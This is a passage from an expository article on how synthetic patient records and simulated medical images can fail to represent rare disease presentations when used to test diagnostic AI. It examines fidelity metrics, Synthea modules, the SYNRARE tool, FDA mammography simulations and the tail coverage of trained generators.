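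According to *TVineSynth* (2025), each real patient gets a 1 if they fall inside the synthetic support and a 0 if they don't, and the published score is the mean. A developer can therefore measure coverage of rare presentations separately by averaging only those patients' scores. In the example, that average is 0%.

Whether a synthetic patient counts as resembling a real one depends on how the software measures similarity. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) describes β-recall as checking whether each real data point is "close enough" to a synthetic one. A patient with hereditary angioedema might match a synthetic patient with appendicitis on 30 variables and differ only in having a parent with unexplained swelling. A distance measure that weights all variables equally would place the two close together, even though the family history is the clue to the right diagnosis.

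α-precision has a different drawback for testing rare cases, because it rewards patients who are typical as well as realistic. Suppose a developer deliberately fills half of a test set with patients who have one of the 100 rare diagnoses. The smallest region that holds 95% of the real patients contains none of them, so α-precision at that setting is at most 0.5, when the ideal is 0.95. The set scores badly for containing the patients the developer wanted. Comparing synthetic rare cases only with real rare cases avoids this.

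Some software simplifies the calculation in a way that worsens the problem. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) uses one such version, from the SynthCity package, and explains that it defines the regions by distance from the centre of the real data. A patient with an extreme but genuine blood count therefore looks suspect, while a record in an empty gap between two groups of real patients may pass. Jiang and colleagues left out both measures for full hospital records because the exact calculation takes too much computing.

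### Relationships within subgroups

To check whether a generator gives atypical presentations to the right patients, a developer compares the same conditional frequency in the two datasets:

gap = P_synthetic(A | D, G) − P_real(A | D, G)

Here A is the atypical feature, D the disease and G the group of patients. In the German study, 19% of heart attack cases had no chest discomfort. Suppose that 30% of heart attack patients have diabetes, and that 30% of those with diabetes lack chest discomfort, compared with 14.3% of the others. A generator that removes chest discomfort from 19% of cases at random gives both groups a rate of 19%. The gap is then zero overall but −11 percentage points for patients with diabetes.

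Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025), in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, call the preservation of such relationships "intersectional fidelity". In one of their examples, obesity and poverty together make diabetes more severe, and a generator can lose this combined effect even if it reproduces the effect of each separately. Their paper is mainly about training data, but the same fault would distort a test.

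The usual check on relationships is much less complete. Jiang and colleagues compared how often pairs of diagnoses occur together, but only for the 50 most common codes, which form 1,225 of the roughly 24 million possible pairs among all codes. The example above also involves three features (heart attack, diabetes and chest discomfort), so comparing pairs might not reveal the fault.

The number of real patients limits how precise this comparison can be. If six of a hospital's 20 diabetic women over 80 with heart attacks had no chest discomfort, the true rate could be roughly 20 percentage points higher or lower than the observed 30%. Generating more synthetic patients like them can't reduce that uncertainty. For this reason, Koul and colleagues warn against making 1,000 synthetic records from ten Native American patients.

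They also suggest numerical limits for deciding whether to trust a model trained on synthetic data, including a divergence from real data of no more than 10%. By total variation distance, a common measure, the generator that omits 100 diagnoses diverges by only 5% and would pass. Another of their limits, a drop in sensitivity of no more than 5% in under-represented groups, is much more relevant to rare cases. Kahaki and colleagues doubt that universal limits make sense, because the meaning of a score depends on the type of image, the features chosen and the intended use.

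### Statistical tests for images

The best-known score for synthetic images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the FID compares the averages and spread of those numbers in the real and synthetic sets. It describes a whole set, so it cannot identify individual faulty images. *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (2025) examined synthetic mammograms whose FID was between 10 and 50, the usual range for such images. The distribution of breast areas in these mammograms still differed from that in real patients.

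A tool published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2026 compares the structure of images more directly. Virginia Tech statistician Yulia Gel developed it with colleagues there and at three other universities, according to the university's account in Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026). The tool combines statistics with computational topology, which describes shape through features such as connected pieces and holes. The team compared synthetic mammograms with real ones at different radiation doses to judge whether the synthetic images could replace patient data in trials of imaging devices.

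Gel wants trials on synthetic data to reach the same conclusions as trials on patients. That is a better standard than visual similarity because it ties realism to a particular use. But the Virginia Tech account gives no error rates and mentions no test on rare findings. Comparing whole sets of images has trouble with rare findings because the real sample may not include them. If a type of tumour appears in 1 mammogram in 2,000, a sample of 500 real images will usually contain none. The tool could help with rare tumours if someone gathered enough real examples and ran the comparison on those alone.

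William & Mary's *making medical images make sense* (2025) describes a related method for brain scans. The method treats each scan as a continuous function and calculates confidence regions across the whole brain, which can show where synthetic scans differ from real ones. Knowing where they differ is more useful to a developer than a single score, though this method too compares groups of scans.

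OC Academy's *synthetic radiomics data validation flaws* summarises a June 2026 paper in *European Radiology* by García-Hidalgo and colleagues, who studied measurements taken from medical images in 50 public datasets. Generators with better quality scores tended to produce synthetic data that improved diagnostic models more. Among datasets from the same generator, however, better scores were not linked to greater improvement. This finding is about training models, but it is a reason not to treat a high quality score as evidence that a test will be accurate.

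### Review by clinicians

Clinicians can recognise medically implausible details that a statistical score averages out, yet many developers never ask them to check synthetic data. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies of synthetic medical images. Only 50 included evidence from human readers, while 101 used an automated quality measure.

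Readers usually have to say whether each image is real. In *MAM-E* (2023), a radiologist with 30 years' experience rated mammograms, half of them synthetic, and did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.49). Synthetic images are harder to identify when readers can't see fine detail. *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms* (2022) showed three specialists 180 mammograms, shrunk to at most 532 pixels high so that known artifacts would not reveal which were synthetic. That was reasonable for a study of overall anatomy, but a diagnostic AI given full-size images also receives the artifacts.

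Human review can also be too lenient. *Simultaneous Dual-View Mammogram Synthesis Using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026) generated pairs of views of the same breast. A non-expert judged 94% of the pairs anatomically consistent, but statistical tests of how well the two views matched showed clear differences from real pairs.

Even skilled reviewers cannot judge coverage by looking at one case at a time, because 1,000 copies of one convincing patient would pass. They may also reject a valid case because it is unusual, so for rare presentations it is better to ask them "Could this patient exist?" than "Is this record real?" Mixing in real atypical cases also helps, because it shows how often reviewers reject genuine patients.

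### Combinations that no real patient has

A generator can also make the opposite error and produce patients who do not exist. Pilgram, El Emam and colleagues (2025), in *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, defined a hallucination as a synthetic record with no exact match in the population. If S is the set of synthetic records and P the population, then:

hallucination rate = |S \ P| ÷ |S|

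where S \ P means the records in S that are not in P.

Researchers treated each of 12 large health datasets as a complete population, so that they would know every record in it. They made 6,354 versions of these datasets with different sets of variables, and trained seven types of generator on 10,000 records from each version. The median hallucination rate was 99.1%, and it rose as the data became more complex.

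This is less alarming than it sounds, because the definition counts any record without an exact match as a hallucination. With 20 variables of ten values each, there are 10²⁰ possible records, so hardly any two patients match exactly. Even a real patient from the next town would probably count as a hallucination. Pilgram and colleagues chose the definition partly because it avoids an arbitrary threshold for similarity.

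They then trained models to predict patients' outcomes from the synthetic records and tested them on real patients. For most types of generator, the hallucination rate made no difference to accuracy. In the worst case, the AUC fell by 0.0002 for each percentage point of hallucinations, or 0.02 if every record was hallucinated. The team could estimate this effect only where the rate varied enough, in about a fifth of the trained generators. Models trained on synthetic data generally performed worse than those trained on real data, but the hallucination rate doesn't explain the loss.

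Pilgram and colleagues suggest that many hallucinations involve variables unrelated to the outcome, or rare values that seldom affect average performance. Neither explanation is very reassuring for tests on rare cases, where a rare value may decide the diagnosis. If one faulty record in a set of 59 makes a good system appear to miss a case, the developer needs 93 cases instead of 59.

Some hallucinations are mistakes, and others are plausible patients who are not in the data. Pilgram and colleagues give a woman with prostate cancer as an example of a mistake, and a man with breast cancer, in a population that has no such man, as an example of a plausible patient. But a
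 woman with prostate cancer may not be a mistake, since a transgender woman may have "female" in her record and still have a prostate.

The source data alone cannot show whether a combination missing from it is impossible or just rare. If a combination never occurs among 45,517 patients, its true frequency could be as high as 1 in 15,000 (with 95% confidence). In a country of 80 million, that would be more than 5,000 people. For example, polycythemia vera hidden by a vitamin B12 deficiency is a real combination that most hospitals' records would not contain.

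Automated checks can also mistake valid rare cases for errors. ScoreCard reports a constraint violation rate, the share of synthetic images that break at least one rule. Some rules could come from anatomy, such as limits on the shape of a skull. But Kahaki and colleagues also count a feature as a violation when it falls outside the range found in the real reference images, and their pathology test used 16 of these images. A valid rare case could easily fall outside that range.

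Written medical rules can exclude most impossible records. A national registry or a much larger set of records can show that a combination of findings exists, but can't prove that it doesn't. For cases that these sources don't settle, a developer needs specialists in the relevant diseases, who can judge whether a mechanism could produce the findings and look for published cases. Specialists can also be wrong, as the Swiss patient's doctors were at first.

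### The measures that a claim about rare cases needs

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a synthetic test set represents heart attacks without chest discomfort. Overall R² and an overall classifier score say almost nothing about that. The claim needs measures for those patients in particular:

- **Coverage by presentation.** The developer lists the ways such a heart attack can appear, such as breathlessness or pain in the upper abdomen, and counts the clearly different synthetic cases of each. A real sample of the same size provides the comparison.
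- **Relationships within the group.** The synthetic patients should match real ones in age, sex, diabetes and anaemia, and the developer should report the uncertainty in each comparison.
- **β-recall and a classifier test on atypical cases only.** The real patients in these tests must be ones the generator never used as source data.
- **Rule violations and specialist review.** Specialists judge the unseen combinations without knowing which cases are synthetic, and some of the cases they see are real.

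The first three require real patients with the rare presentation. Within a year or two, a large hospital could supply enough patients who had heart attacks without chest discomfort. Too few patients have polycythemia vera hidden by a vitamin deficiency to estimate frequencies or train a classifier, so the developer has only medical rules, case reports and specialists' opinions. These sources can support a claim that the synthetic cases are plausible, but not that they occur in the same proportions as in real life.

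## Simulators built from medical knowledge

A simulator built from medical knowledge can produce a patient whom no hospital has recorded, if someone has written rules for that patient. The best-known simulator of health records is Synthea, an open-source program from MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. According to MITRE's *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview*, Synthea's disease rules come from public statistics and care guidelines, not from real people's data.

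### How Synthea produces a patient

Synthea first creates a person whose age, sex, race, income and home town fit census data, then simulates that person's life from birth. Each disease or type of care has its own module, which works like a flow chart. *Leveraging Generative AI to Enhance Synthea Module Development* (Kramer, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes modules as states connected by transitions. A state is a point in the illness or its care, such as the onset of a disease, a symptom, a visit or a prescription. A direct transition always leads to the same state, a distributed transition leads to one of several states at random with set probabilities, and a conditional transition depends on a fact about the patient, such as age.

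By default, Synthea runs the simulation in seven-day steps. At each step, it moves the patient through each module until a state makes them wait. A Delay state holds the patient for a set or random period, and a Guard state holds them until they meet a condition, such as turning 40.

Synthea's *Generic Module Framework*, the guide for module writers, separates falling ill from getting a diagnosis. A ConditionOnset state gives the patient the disease, but the diagnosis code goes into the record only when the patient reaches an Encounter state, such as a check-up or an emergency visit. Some patients never reach one, so their disease is never diagnosed.

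A simulation could be very useful in a test of missed diagnoses, because real records do not show which patients have an undiagnosed disease. The tester can find out who has the disease in a simulation, but has to save this information separately because the patient's record contains only what doctors diagnosed.

### A heart attack module with a missing branch

The following module is invented and much simpler than a real one:

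1. A Guard holds the patient until age 45.
2. Each year, a distributed transition gives 0.5% of patients a heart attack and sends the rest back to wait another year.
3. A ConditionOnset state starts the heart attack.
4. A Symptom state adds chest pain.
5. After a two-hour Delay, the patient reaches an emergency department. Synthea records the heart attack, an electrocardiogram and a blood test.
6. After a five-hour Delay, the patient has a procedure to open the artery, and the module ends.

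The probability that a patient follows a particular path is the product of the probabilities of its transitions:

P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

In this module, every patient with a heart attack passes through step 4, so the probability of a heart attack without chest pain is zero. A run with ten million heart attacks would contain no such patient, even if the module accurately matched the real number of heart attacks.

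To add the missing patients, the author replaces step 4 with a distributed transition. With rounded German figures from Altstidl's study, the transition sends 81% of patients to chest pain, 12% to breathlessness and 7% to other symptoms. A thousand simulated heart attacks then include about 190 without chest pain. The author can also ignore the real frequencies and send half the patients to breathlessness. On average, 118 heart attacks would then be enough to produce 59 breathless patients.

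That still gives the atypical symptoms to random patients. To link them to diabetes, the author first adds a conditional transition, then sets separate probabilities for patients with and without diabetes. With the invented rates used earlier, the overall rate stays at 19%, but 47% of the patients with atypical symptoms now have diabetes, compared with 30% of all heart attack patients.

An author can add any number of such conditions but will soon lack evidence for the probabilities. The German study linked four yes-or-no factors to the absence of chest discomfort. Those factors divide patients into 16 groups, and each group needs its own rate. The study had about 170 patients without chest discomfort, an average of about 11 per group.

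The later steps need changing too. If all three branches rejoin at step 5, breathless patients get their procedure as quickly as everyone else, but in the German hospital they waited much longer. An AI that reads the whole record would be tested on an unrealistic case, even though the symptoms were right.

A module can leave out numeric values as well as branches. To explain Synthea, Truong and Röttger describe a simplified module for cystic fibrosis, a genetic disease that doctors diagnose from the chloride in a patient's sweat. The module draws the chloride level evenly from 60 to 80 mmol/L, so it never generates a patient at 59 or 81, even if doctors see such patients in practice.

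Simulating how diseases interact requires rules that connect their modules. Synthea can run one module for vitamin B12 deficiency and another for polycythemia vera in the same patient, but the deficiency will not hide the cancer unless one module stores a fact about the patient (an "attribute" in Synthea) and the other reads it before setting the blood counts. Developers can write such links only for combinations they already know about.

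### Synthetic Massachusetts and the real one

Missing branches have shown up in Synthea's own data. Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, examined SyntheticMass, a ready-made Synthea population of 1,193,439 people meant to mirror Massachusetts. They calculated four measures that US health programmes use to judge quality of care and compared the results with published rates for real patients. In the table, COPD stands for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease.

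| Measure | SyntheticMass | Massachusetts | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had appropriate screening for colorectal cancer | 68.7% | 77.3% | 69.8% |
| Died within 30 days of admission for a COPD flare-up | 0.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Had a complication after hip or knee replacement | 0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Had high blood pressure brought under control | 0% | 74.5% | 69.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives 63% for screening, based on different counts.)

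Both zeros seem to have occurred because nobody wrote a path in Synthea that leads to those outcomes. SyntheticMass had 207 joint replacements in the year studied. At the real Massachusetts rate, about six of those patients would have had a complication, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.2%. The measure counts eight kinds of complication, but Chen and colleagues found that Synthea directly used the code for only one of them, pneumonia. For blood pressure, the count was 0 out of 241,311 patients, which rules out chance.

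The COPD result is less clear, because only 409 admissions met the strict definition and only three of those patients died, compared with about 29 expected at the Massachusetts rate. When the team counted every admission of a patient with COPD, whatever the reason, the death rate rose to 4.7% in the paper's table and 5.7% in its text. Both figures are closer to the real rate, but they describe a different group of patients.

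Chen and colleagues attribute the gaps to how authors write modules. Synthea follows clinical guidelines, which describe what should happen, while quality measures detect cases where care fell short or went wrong. Synthea therefore did fairly well on screening, where the module only needs the probability that a patient gets a test, but badly on outcomes, which depend on many features of the patient and the care. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar cause for the high obesity rate among synthetic adults, which was 62.6% compared with 23.3% in Massachusetts. Simulated patients who became obese may never have lost weight.

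Checking only how common each disease was would not have revealed the blood pressure problem, because 30.9% of adults in SyntheticMass had high blood pressure, close to the national figure of 33.4%. The records included about the right number of patients with the condition, but none whose treatment had worked. They also included no complications after joint surgery, so they could not have shown whether an AI meant to warn of these complications would detect them.

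These figures are for an old version of Synthea that had 38 modules. Synthea's *Releases* lists later changes to the high blood pressure module and a rewrite of the metabolic syndrome module, on which the blood pressure measure depended. Synthea's developers have also added modules for sepsis, spina bifida, cerebral palsy and acute myeloid leukaemia, more ways to draw random values, and a tool that exports patients' symptoms. Some of the gaps Chen and colleagues found may well have closed, but the release notes don't include new rates for the four measures.

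Synthea now has more than 90 modules, according to its project page. That is more than twice as many as in 2019, but few compared with the 10,000 rare diseases. The project began with the ten most common reasons for seeing a primary care doctor and the ten conditions that caused the most years of life lost. Later choices have also favoured well-documented conditions. The US government's *Synthetic Data Challenge Factsheet* (2022) lists one programme's criteria for choosing new modules, including the availability of care maps and reliable figures for how common the condition is. These criteria are sensible for simulating a realistic population, but many rare diseases would not meet them. Even for hereditary angioedema, which researchers have studied fairly well, published estimates of how common it is differ.

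### SYNRARE and rare diseases at a set distance

SYNRARE, which Truong and Röttger described in July 2026, does not require detailed knowledge of each rare disease. The user makes an altered copy of an existing module for a common disease. Patients from the original module have the common disease, while those from the copy stand in for people with a rare one.

Three settings control the difference. The first widens the spread of values in each state, the second shifts them up or down, and the third sets the probability that each state changes. If values are drawn evenly from 25 to 50, for example, setting the shift to 2 could move that range as far as 50 to 75. Truong and Röttger recommend settings between 1 and 1.5 for small changes. A separate option adjusts patients for body weight, which makes average systolic blood pressure 25 mmHg higher in the heaviest of five groups than in patients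 of normal weight.

Truong and Röttger's only worked example starts from bronchitis. They set the spread to 1.1 and the shift to 1.2, applied the change to every state, and plotted both groups of patients using principal component analysis, which reduces many variables to a few that capture most of the variation. The groups looked similar on the plot, so Truong and Röttger conclude that simple models such as logistic regression would have difficulty telling them apart.

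The plot alone is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the researchers report no results from logistic regression or any other classifier. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which patients vary most, which may not be the directions that separate the two groups. A classifier could separate them using a small but consistent difference in one blood test that is invisible on the plot. The researchers also did not compare the altered patients with people who have a real rare lung disease.

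SYNRARE would still be useful for measuring how large a difference an algorithm needs to find a rare group. A developer could make the group 1% of all patients, increase the shift in small steps, and record the shift at which the algorithm starts to find those patients. The developer could also compare two algorithms under the same conditions. Truong and Röttger intend the tool for technical tests of this kind and say that it is not meant to help people understand a particular disease.

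SYNRARE cannot give a miss rate for a real disease, because rare diseases don't usually differ from common ones by small shifts in every variable. For example, the patient's history may be what distinguishes hereditary angioedema from appendicitis. SYNRARE's automatic changes alter the values in existing states, so they would not create a family history that the original module lacked. An expert can load a custom module that includes one, but then the expert is again supplying the knowledge.

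Truong and Röttger also warn that Synthea produces "idealized" disease courses. Real records, especially those of patients with rare diseases, often have missing and misleading data. An algorithm that finds the rare group in tidy synthetic records may do worse in a hospital.

### Simulated mammograms

For images, the equivalent of a disease module is a digital model of the body combined with a simulation of the scanner's physics. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration built such a system, VICTRE, for breast imaging. In *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018) used it to repeat a trial that had been run with real women, this time entirely on a computer.

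The program generates a random digital breast from fat, glandular tissue, ducts, blood vessels and ligaments, then compresses it as a mammography machine would. In some breasts it inserts a lesion, either a mass with spiky edges or a cluster of five tiny calcium deposits. It then traces simulated X-rays through the tissue to a model of a Siemens detector. The process uses no real images, but the physical properties of the tissues and the machine come from measurements.

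The trial compared ordinary mammography, which takes a flat X-ray, with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of layers. It used 2,986 virtual patients and 30 computer readers, while the trial with real women had 326 patients and 31 radiologists. The table gives the change in AUC from mammography to tomosynthesis, so a positive number means tomosynthesis did better.

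| Lesions | Simulated trial | Trial with real women |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.059 | +0.043 |
| Masses | +0.090 | +0.065 |
| Calcium deposits | +0.027 | −0.047 |

The overall result agrees well, and the test was fair because the team set lesion difficulty using mammography alone and did not look at tomosynthesis results until the models were final. The simulated mammography AUC of 0.90 is weaker evidence of realism, since the team had adjusted the lesions to bring it close to published values.

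For calcium deposits, the two trials had opposite results. The human result is uncertain because it comes from only 29 lesions, and taken alone it is compatible with no difference. But the gap between the two trials is more than twice its standard error, so chance is not a very good explanation. Badano and colleagues suggest that the virtual patients were too still, since real patients move slightly, which blurs small deposits. The human trial also counted any lesion with some calcium in it, while the simulation used one fixed pattern.

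The simulation also included only one shape of mass and one cluster of deposits, with no examples of the distorted tissue and asymmetries that made up 15% of lesions in the human trial. Its readers had an easier job than radiologists do. *In silico imaging clinical trials* explains that they knew the lesion's shape and location in advance and only had to decide whether it was there.

Badano and colleagues suggest that simulated trials could study conditions too rare for trials with patients. This use is attractive, but an error like the one for calcium deposits would be hardest to notice there. The team could spot the disagreement only because someone had already run the trial with real women.

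### Testing mammography AI on simulated breasts

VICTRE compared two kinds of imaging machine. M-SYNTH, a later dataset from the same FDA group, applies the method to AI. Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*, made 1,200 digital breasts, 300 at each of four levels of breast density, from mostly fat to mostly glandular. They varied three other things:

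- the radius of the mass (5, 7 or 9 mm, though the largest did not fit in the two denser types of breast);
- the density of the mass (1.0, 1.06 or 1.1 times that of glandular tissue);
- the X-ray dose (20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the recommended amount).

This makes 150 combinations with about 300 images each, or roughly 45,000 in total. Half the breasts have a mass. A study of real patients could not use this design because it would give the same women several doses of radiation for no medical reason.

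The team trained a small neural network on some of the images and tested it on others. It detected large or dense masses more easily than small or faint ones, and in most cases it did best in fatty breasts and worst in dense ones. The effect of dose is harder to interpret. According to the paper's abstract, performance dropped as the dose fell but also peaked below the recommended dose, while according to the results section, dose had minimal impact.

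These networks had learned from simulated breasts, so the results show little about AI built for real patients. In a more relevant test, Sizikova and colleagues trained the same kind of network on 410 real mammograms and tested it on M-SYNTH. It scored lower overall but showed similar trends for mass size and breast density. The lower score could mean that the simulated masses were hard to find, or only that simulated images look different from real ones. Sizikova and colleagues recommend M-SYNTH for comparisons but acknowledge that it may not indicate how well a system would do in practice.

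The trends are also what radiologists would expect, which is a useful check that the simulation gives sensible results. But a developer needs to know how much performance drops, and the study did not compare the size of the simulated drop with that in real women.

Each test in M-SYNTH used 50 images, about 25 of them with a mass. Even if an AI found all 25, its true miss rate could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Finding all of 59 masses would lower that limit to 5%, and a simulator can easily generate the extra cases. Inserting a mass and taking the image took about 21 minutes for a fatty breast and 5 minutes for a dense one, so 59 masses in fatty breasts would take about 21 hours on one graphics processor.

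In *T-SYNTH*, Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues (2025) extended the method to paired mammography and tomosynthesis images, with a new model in which tumours grow more easily into soft tissue. The dataset has 9,000 images, and AI detectors trained and tested on it showed the same trends as before. A simulator might help where real images are scarce. The real collection that the team used for comparison had only 98 images of dense breasts with a finding, while T-SYNTH has 900.

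But masses are the only abnormalities in T-SYNTH and M-SYNTH. A cancer that shows up only as calcium deposits or distorted tissue cannot appear in either, just as a heart attack without chest pain could not appear in the first version of the module. Wiedeman and colleagues plan to add other abnormalities and a more varied model of lesions. They also report that their images look different from real ones, and that much of the difference comes from image processing that manufacturers keep secret.

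### What control is worth

The main advantage of a simulator is that the tester sets the correct answer instead of relying on a doctor's label. T-SYNTH provides the exact outline of every tumour, whereas Wiedeman and colleagues found that boxes drawn on the real images sometimes contained several lesions.

A simulator also lets testers change one feature of a case and keep the rest fixed. They can image one digital breast with and without a mass, or run one Synthea patient through a heart attack with chest pain and then with breathlessness. If the AI detects the heart attack with chest pain but misses the one with breathlessness, the symptoms are the reason, because nothing else has changed. Real patients without chest discomfort are also older and more often diabetic, so a higher miss rate among them could have several causes. The same method would expose a shortcut such as relying on a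 chest drain to detect pneumothorax, if the simulator could draw drains.

Control also helps when nobody knows how common a presentation is. A developer can report the miss rate for each branch separately and calculate the weighted average later. If better figures for each branch's share of real patients appear, the developer can update the average without rerunning the test.

These advantages apply only to branches that someone has written, and they depend on how much the cases within each branch vary. Fifty-nine breathless patients from one path may differ in age and blood pressure but share the same sequence of events. That is better than 59 rewordings of one description, but a system that handles one of these patients will probably handle most of the others, so the 95% confidence that 59 cases normally give would be too high.

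### Filling in the missing branches

Defenders of simulators can reply that authors need not rely on memory alone. Published case reports describe thousands of unusual presentations, and rare-disease databases list the signs of each disease. An author who checks a standard reference would immediately learn that heart attacks can occur without chest pain. Patient.info's *Acute myocardial infarction*, for instance, mentions abdominal discomfort, jaw pain and, in elderly patients, confusion.

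This reply is largely right for presentations that doctors have described. A single reliable case report is enough to justify a new branch, and the masked blood cancer has more than 20 reports. A tester can check whether an AI recognises such patients without knowing how common they are.

The work of building a module is a bigger obstacle, since it usually takes both a clinician and a Synthea expert. Kramer and colleagues, who work on Synthea at MITRE, tested whether language models could do more of this work. They chose hyperthyroidism, an overactive thyroid, which had no module. When asked only for a module in the right file format, GPT-4o left out any waiting period, so its module gave the whole population the disease at birth.

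The team then used a more careful procedure, in which a language model first wrote a disease profile (a numbered list of facts about the disease) based on clinical guidelines the team supplied. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each turned the profile into a module. Claude scored every module against the profile, and the models revised their work ten times. Two modules scored near 100%, but a Synthea expert found that neither was ready for use. Both contained invented medical codes, and one had missing transitions.

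Those models date from 2024, and current ones write much better code, so such faults are probably less common now. Two other problems don't depend on coding skill. First, the scoring compared each module with the profile, so a module could score 100% and still have no branch for a presentation that the profile left out. Second, Kramer and colleagues had to calculate by hand how common the disease was in different groups, and they found the published information incomplete and contradictory, even for a common and well-documented disease.

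Databases and case reports also have gaps. A list of signs does not show which ones occur together, so whoever builds a patient from it has to decide which to combine. Case reports describe whole patients, but doctors tend to publish the striking ones, and an unremarkable presentation that leads to a missed diagnosis may never reach a journal.

Both sources also describe people whose disease a doctor eventually recognised. In Japan, doctors may have diagnosed only a fifth of people with hereditary angioedema. If the undiagnosed people have milder or more unusual attacks, databases don't list those signs and authors can't write branches for them. Hospital records may still contain some of their visits under the wrong diagnosis.

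## Generators trained on patient data

A generator trained on patient data can learn presentations that no module author has thought to write a branch for. For example, if a hospital's records show that diabetic patients often have heart attacks without chest pain, the generator can learn that pattern. However, it learns only from the patients in its source data, which may include just one or two patients with a rare presentation, or none.

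### How these generators learn

An adversarial network consists of two programs that train against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into a fake record, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that a record x is real. Gu and colleagues give the standard objective:

min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average covers real records and the second covers generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the sum of the two averages and the generator to lower it. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator distinguishes real records from generated ones no better than chance.

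The generator can get close to that point without producing every kind of patient. In the invented hospital, the best possible classifier was right only 52.4% of the time even though all 100 rare diagnoses were missing, so adding them would make the generated records only slightly harder to detect. In a more severe failure, called mode collapse, the generator keeps producing the same few kinds of record that pass as real.

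Autoregressive transformers, the design behind chatbots, treat a patient's record as a sequence and predict each item from the ones before it:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

An item can be one diagnosis code or a whole visit. Training adjusts the model to make the real records as probable as possible. To create a patient, the program draws an item from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the record, and repeats with a new prediction until it draws an end marker.

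Diffusion models, which many recent image generators use, learn to remove noise. During training, the program adds random noise ε to a real image in many small steps:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) × x_{t−1} + √β_t × ε

Here β_t sets the amount of noise at step t. A neural network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image. To create a new image, the program starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. Gu and colleagues describe diffusion training as stable and free from mode collapse, but the network still learns by reducing its average error across the training images.

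### Why average-case training neglects rare cases

Because training reduces an average, an error on a rare case has little effect on the total. Suppose a transformer predicts that a diagnosis has frequency q when its real frequency is p. With the usual loss function, the error adds this much to the average loss per patient:

p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

In the invented hospital, the most common diagnosis has a frequency of 0.40, and predicting 0.36 would add 0.0034 to the training loss. Each rare diagnosis has a frequency of 0.0005, and predicting a tenth of that would add only 0.0007. The training penalty for a 10% error on the common diagnosis is therefore about five times as large as the penalty for a 90% error on a rare one.

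The loss is lowest when the model predicts every diagnosis at its true frequency, so with enough data and training it should get the rare frequencies right too. Learning which patients have a rare diagnosis is harder. For a diagnosis code that occurs in 1 of 10,000 visits, training lowers the code's score slightly 9,999 times and raises it sharply once. These adjustments balance when the predicted frequency is correct, but the model has only that one example of a patient with the condition.

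Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AdaPCLA*, describe a way to strengthen this signal. At the start of training, they add a bonus to each code's score, larger for rarer codes, that brings every code's probability to about 50%. They then reduce the bonus to zero, so the model has to raise its own scores for rare codes to compensate. When they kept the bonus fixed throughout training and removed it only for generation, they could not calculate the scores for rare pairs, presumably because the model had stopped producing any.

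The team tested AdaPCLA on diagnosis codes from a Boston hospital. They took the pairs of codes in each synthetic visit that included a rare code and measured what share also occurred in the source data. The share was 5.2% for HALO, an earlier transformer, and 11.1% for AdaPCLA. On a newer set of records from the same hospital, the shares were 5.0% and 8.2%. These are large relative gains, but about nine in ten of AdaPCLA's rare pairs were still absent from the source data. Some of them could be genuine combinations that the hospital had not yet seen. Real patients left out of training would also have some new pairs, so AdaPCLA's score should be compared with theirs.

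Cui and colleagues also show how to change a code's frequency after training, which could help a tester who wants more rare cases. The program adds this amount to the code's score:

ln(p_new ÷ (1 − p_new)) − ln(p_old ÷ (1 − p_old))

Raising a diagnosis from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 means adding about 4.6 to its log-odds, which multiplies its odds by about 101. The method assumes that patients with the diagnosis look the same in both populations. If the generator gives a rare disease to the wrong patients, the method will also produce many more such cases.

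### Five generators on one hospital's records

The June 2026 benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, cited earlier for its measures, also shows how much of the tail each generator loses. It uses records from the public database MIMIC-III, with 6,955 diagnosis codes. The team trained two adversarial networks (MedGAN and CorGAN) and three transformers (HALO, PromptEHR and a small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019), then generated about 10,000 synthetic patients with each.

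| Generator | Type | Overall R² | Distinct codes | Coverage | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | transformer | 0.95 | 3,849 | 55% | 0.33 |
| MedGAN | adversarial | 0.98 | 2,429 | 35% | 0.06 |
| GPT-2 | transformer | 0.87 | 2,244 | 32% | 0.36 |
| PromptEHR | transformer | 0.87 | 1,772 | 25% | 0.32 |
| CorGAN | adversarial | 0.62 | 1,467 | 21% | 0.13 |

MedGAN had the highest R² but produced 1,420 fewer codes than HALO. GPT-2 produced 472 more codes than PromptEHR, although the two had almost the same R².

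The ten frequency groups run from the most common codes to the least common, and agreement with the real data fell steeply from the fifth group onward. By the seventh, CorGAN and GPT-2 had an R² near zero, so GPT-2's overall R² of 0.87 comes almost entirely from common codes.

The transformers also produced too few patients with many diagnoses. Some real visits had more than 30 codes, while most synthetic visits had fewer than 15. Patients with many diagnoses are the most likely to have unusual combinations, so a test set from these generators would have too few of those combinations.

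The adversarial networks lose the order of a patient's visits because they merge them all into a single list. A merged record could contain both of the Swiss patient's diagnoses but could not show which was made first.

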